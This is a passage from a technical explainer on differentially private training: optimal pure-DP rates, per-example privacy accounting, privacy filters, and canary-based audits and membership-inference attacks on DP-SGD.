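Pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, needs noise of norm about d/ε times the sensitivity instead of √d/ε. The same construction then gives p = 0.01 and an excess risk of about 0.03. In April 2026, Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, proved that an efficient algorithm can achieve

G₂/√n + Gₖ(d/(nε))^(1−1/k)

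up to logarithms, and that this is nearly the best possible rate. The corresponding worst-case formula gives 100 × (0.001 + 0.01) = 1.1 in the example. That is worthless, because the average gradient has norm at most 1, so the expected risk can't vary by more than 1 over the domain.

Adding noise to clipped gradients does not achieve this rate. With Gaussian noise and a positive δ, spreading a privacy budget over T steps raises the noise in each step by a factor of √T, and averaging over the steps cancels the increase. Under pure privacy, the noise in each step grows by a factor of T, so averaging still leaves the noise √T times too large.

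Lowy therefore adds noise to an approximate minimiser instead of to every gradient. This requires a loss that really is Lipschitz, so the algorithm replaces each example's loss f with its Lipschitz extension:

f_C(w) = inf over v of (f(v) + C‖w − v‖₂)

The extension is convex, C-Lipschitz and never above f. For the one-parameter squared loss ½w², it is the same Huber loss that clipping produces. With more parameters, the extension and clipping can differ, because the clipped gradients may not be the gradients of any loss. For the earlier example u + v²/2 with C = 1, the extension over the whole plane is u.

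Replacing f introduces a bias that grows with the diameter of the domain. The algorithm therefore finds a rough solution, restricts the search to a ball around it, builds new extensions on that ball and repeats. With k = 4 and a starting radius a million times the target radius, the radius falls to about 16 times the target after one round and 1.7 times after two, ignoring constants.

### Charging each example for its own gradient

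A better error rate does not change how DP-SGD calculates ε. If every example takes part in every step, a gradient of norm aC has the same privacy loss as a gradient of norm C with noise multiplier z/a. In the earlier calculation with z = 5, 100 steps gave an ε of about 12. An example whose gradient norm stayed at C/10 would have an ε of about 1 over the same steps.

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate a separate ε for each training example without changing the training algorithm or its worst-case guarantee. After each step, they compute each example's privacy loss from the norm of its clipped gradient and add it to that example's total.

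Computing each example's privacy loss exactly would require its gradient at every step. Yu and colleagues instead measured all the gradient norms three times per pass over the data and used the latest values in between. They also rounded each norm to a multiple of C/100, where C is the clipping threshold, so they had to compute only 100 different privacy losses. This reduced the accounting time for one CIFAR-10 run from more than seven hours to less than three seconds. For 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact values.

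The results differed widely between datasets:

| Dataset | 10th percentile of ε | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Share at the worst-case ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 | about 35% |
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.7 | about 3% |

On CIFAR-10, where the worst-case ε was 7.8, 30 per cent of the images had an ε of 4.9 or less, but the median was only 14 per cent below the worst case. The worst-case bound was therefore loose for a large minority of the images and fairly accurate for the rest. Yu and colleagues suggest that gradients shrink sooner on MNIST, an easier task, because the loss falls quickly.

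These figures also depend on the clipping threshold C. If C is lower than every gradient norm, each clipped gradient has norm C, and individual accounting gives no example a smaller ε than the worst-case bound. Automatic clipping has nearly the same effect. A high threshold gives more examples a smaller ε but requires more noise.

Examples with a higher final training loss tended to have a higher ε. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2 per cent higher for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. In a gender classifier trained on face photographs, the average ε was 35.1 per cent higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. These are differences between upper bounds, so they don't prove that more information leaked, but the same researchers found a matching disparity when they ran membership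 attacks. Private training can therefore give the same group lower accuracy and weaker privacy. Giving that group more weight in training might improve its accuracy, but would also increase its influence on the model and its ε.

### What an individual ε does not promise

An individual ε applies to one record and the sequence of models that a particular training run produced. Another run could follow a different path and give the same record a larger ε, so nobody can promise a person the smaller value before training. Only the worst-case ε covers every run and every record someone might add.

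Each person's ε is also sensitive, because it depends on their record. A high ε for a medical record could reveal that the record is unusual. Yu and colleagues show that an organisation can tell each person their own ε without weakening anyone else's guarantee. It can also publish noisy summaries. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, releasing the mean and five quantiles with an additional ε of 0.1 gave errors of about 1 per cent.

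Feldman and Zrnic (2021) proposed a privacy filter that takes advantage of differences between examples' gradient norms and still gives everyone a standard differential privacy guarantee. Each example has the same limit on its total privacy loss, and training stops using an example when it reaches that limit. In full-batch training, an example's privacy loss at each step is proportional to the square of its gradient norm, so an example with norm C/2 can take part in four times as many steps as one with norm C.

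The final ε is the same for everyone, so a filter lets the algorithm use some examples for longer instead of giving their owners stronger privacy. The filter removes examples with large gradients first, and these are often the ones the model still fits badly.

### How a planted example tests the bound

Individual accounting still gives upper bounds on privacy loss. An audit gives a lower bound by attacking the training algorithm. The auditor trains many models, half of them with an extra example called a canary, and tries to tell from each model whether the canary was in its training data. Often, the auditor guesses that it was if the model's loss on the canary is below some cut-off.

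By the definition of differential privacy, the rate of correct detections can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ)/false-alarm rate)

If a test detects the canary half the time with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The measured rates have sampling errors, so the auditor must use a low estimate of the detection rate and a high estimate of the false-alarm rate. With 200 models trained with the canary, 200 trained without it, and 95 per cent confidence intervals, the bound falls to about 1.6.

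Even a perfect attack on 400 models would establish only that ε is at least 4. To establish that ε is at least 10, the attack would have to make no errors on about 81,000 models of each kind. A low result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence of strong privacy.

The audit in *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) needs only one training run because it plants many canaries in that run. Each canary is an artificial gradient with norm C and a single nonzero entry. The auditor sees every noisy update and adds up that entry's values over the whole run. Including the canary shifts this total, which is otherwise mostly noise, by about q√T/z standard deviations, where q is the chance that a step includes the canary.

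In the earlier run with q = 0.01, z = 4 and 10,000 steps, that shift is 0.25 standard deviations. This is too small to detect reliably from a single canary, but comparing many canaries used in the run with many left out reveals it. Agrawal and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each group of totals and calculate a lower bound on ε from the two fits. For a CIFAR-10 model with a theoretical ε of 8, their lower bound was about 6.7. Two earlier single-run methods, which reduced each canary's total to a yes-or-no guess, gave lower bounds of about 4.7 and 3.3.

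Better accounting could therefore lower the ε of 8 by at most about 16 per cent for an attacker who can plant such gradients and watch every update. The result relies on the Gaussian fit, but Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the fit's error is about a thousand times smaller than the δ they used.

### Ordinary inputs and hidden updates

Most attackers see and control less than the worst-case bound allows for. If a company trains a model on its own computers and publishes only the final version, outsiders see no intermediate updates and can at most supply an unusual image or text. A real example's gradient also usually changes direction during training and often shrinks once the model has learned the example, which makes the example's influence harder to find in the final parameters.

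In August 2026, Modi, Balaji and colleagues audited this situation in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. They trained small convolutional networks with a theoretical ε of 10 and planted three kinds of image: one with a wrong label, one altered to make the model predict a chosen class, and one built along the direction in which the training data vary least. They also tested a filter, described below. The table gives the audited ε.

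| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST | MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Altered image | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Least-varied direction | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Even without the filter, none of these audits reached an ε of 4. However, each audit used only 400 models, and the auditors followed two common practices that are not fully rigorous. They chose the best cut-off on the same models they used to measure its success, and they extrapolated from the measured error rates by assuming a Gaussian shape. Both practices tend to raise the result. For a blank image planted in MNIST, the audit gave 3.71 with both. A stricter calculation, which chose the cut-off on half the models and tested it on the other half, gave only 0.18. The true ε for that attacker could lie between 0.18 and 10.

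Hiding the updates does not always help much. Modi and colleagues cite audits that came close to the theoretical ε using only the final model. One audit inserted artificial gradients. Another used ordinary images but, according to Agrawal and colleagues, started training from worst-case parameters.

### Lowering the audited ε without changing the bound

The filter that Modi and colleagues tested removes suspicious examples during training. After each pass, it drops the five examples in each class whose gradients have the largest L-infinity norm. Over 100 passes, this removed 8.3 per cent of MNIST and 10 per cent of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of their 25 main comparisons. In the other, on a dataset of shopping records with ε = 10, accuracy fell from 87.7 to 83.1 per cent.

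The provable ε stays the same because filtering keeps neighbouring datasets neighbouring. Suppose one dataset has examples with scores 5, 3 and 1, and another has the same examples plus one with score 9. Removing the highest-scoring example from each leaves 3 and 1 in the first and 5, 3 and 1 in the second, so they still differ by one example. This argument requires each score to depend only on the example and the current private model.

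The filter often lowered the audited ε to about zero, but not in every case. When the auditors planted 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images together, the result fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. (These figures measure how well an attacker can detect the whole group, so they aren't comparable with an ε for one example.)

Planted gradients can defeat the filter and even make it increase the measured privacy loss. In one attack, 500 artificial gradients had a single entry of 1, and 600 had an entry of −5/6 in the same position, so the two groups cancelled exactly. The filter removed the group with the larger entries and left the other uncancelled, which raised the audited ε for the whole group from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this attack with real inputs because they could not control the gradients' sizes throughout training.

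Filtering also removes rare but legitimate examples. On a version of MNIST with coloured digits, where 95 per cent of each class had its usual colour, the filter dropped 28 and 21 per cent of the two minority groups but less than 1 per cent of the majority groups. When only 0.5 per cent of each class had the unusual colour, it removed all of those examples. Without the filter, minority examples were more exposed than majority ones, as with individual accounting. In a version with a 25 per cent minority, planting a minority example gave an audited ε of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for a majority example.

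### Which ε to believe

Whether the bound is loose matters a lot in practice because deep learning often needs a high ε. At ε = 8, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent could detect almost every training example without violating the guarantee. If the bound were loose for realistic attackers, a model with ε = 8 might still protect people well. Modi and colleagues argue that developers should therefore try to lower the audited ε as well as the provable one.

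The main objection is that a stronger attack may succeed where known ones fail. HAMP, an earlier defence without a privacy proof, protected training data by hiding the model's confidence in its predictions. A later attack used only the predicted labels. In Modi and colleagues' reproduction, it detected 28.5 per cent of planted examples with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The same attack detected 0.95 per cent against their own filter. They accept that an audited ε is not a guarantee and that new attacks may raise it.

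Whether the worst-case bound is realistic also depends on what the attacker can do. In federated learning, participants may see intermediate models and can send arbitrary updates, so the bound describes a plausible threat. A developer who computes all the gradients and publishes only the final model can rule out the attacks used in the strongest audits. In that case, the evidence suggests that most examples leak much less than ε allows, but no proof yet gives a correspondingly smaller ε for deep networks trained this way.

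The reported ε can also understate the privacy loss. Most software calculates ε for adding or removing an example, which measures how well training hides whether someone's record was in the data. An attacker may already know the record was there and want to learn a detail of it, such as its label. The relevant guarantee is then the one for replacing a record, which can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C, twice as much as adding one. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) found that audits using such attacks could measure a privacy loss above the reported ε but within the ε calculated for replacement. A general conversion to the replacement guarantee doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, which turns ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ into ε = 16 and δ of about 0.03. For DP-SGD, Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the replacement guarantee directly, which gives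 a tighter result.
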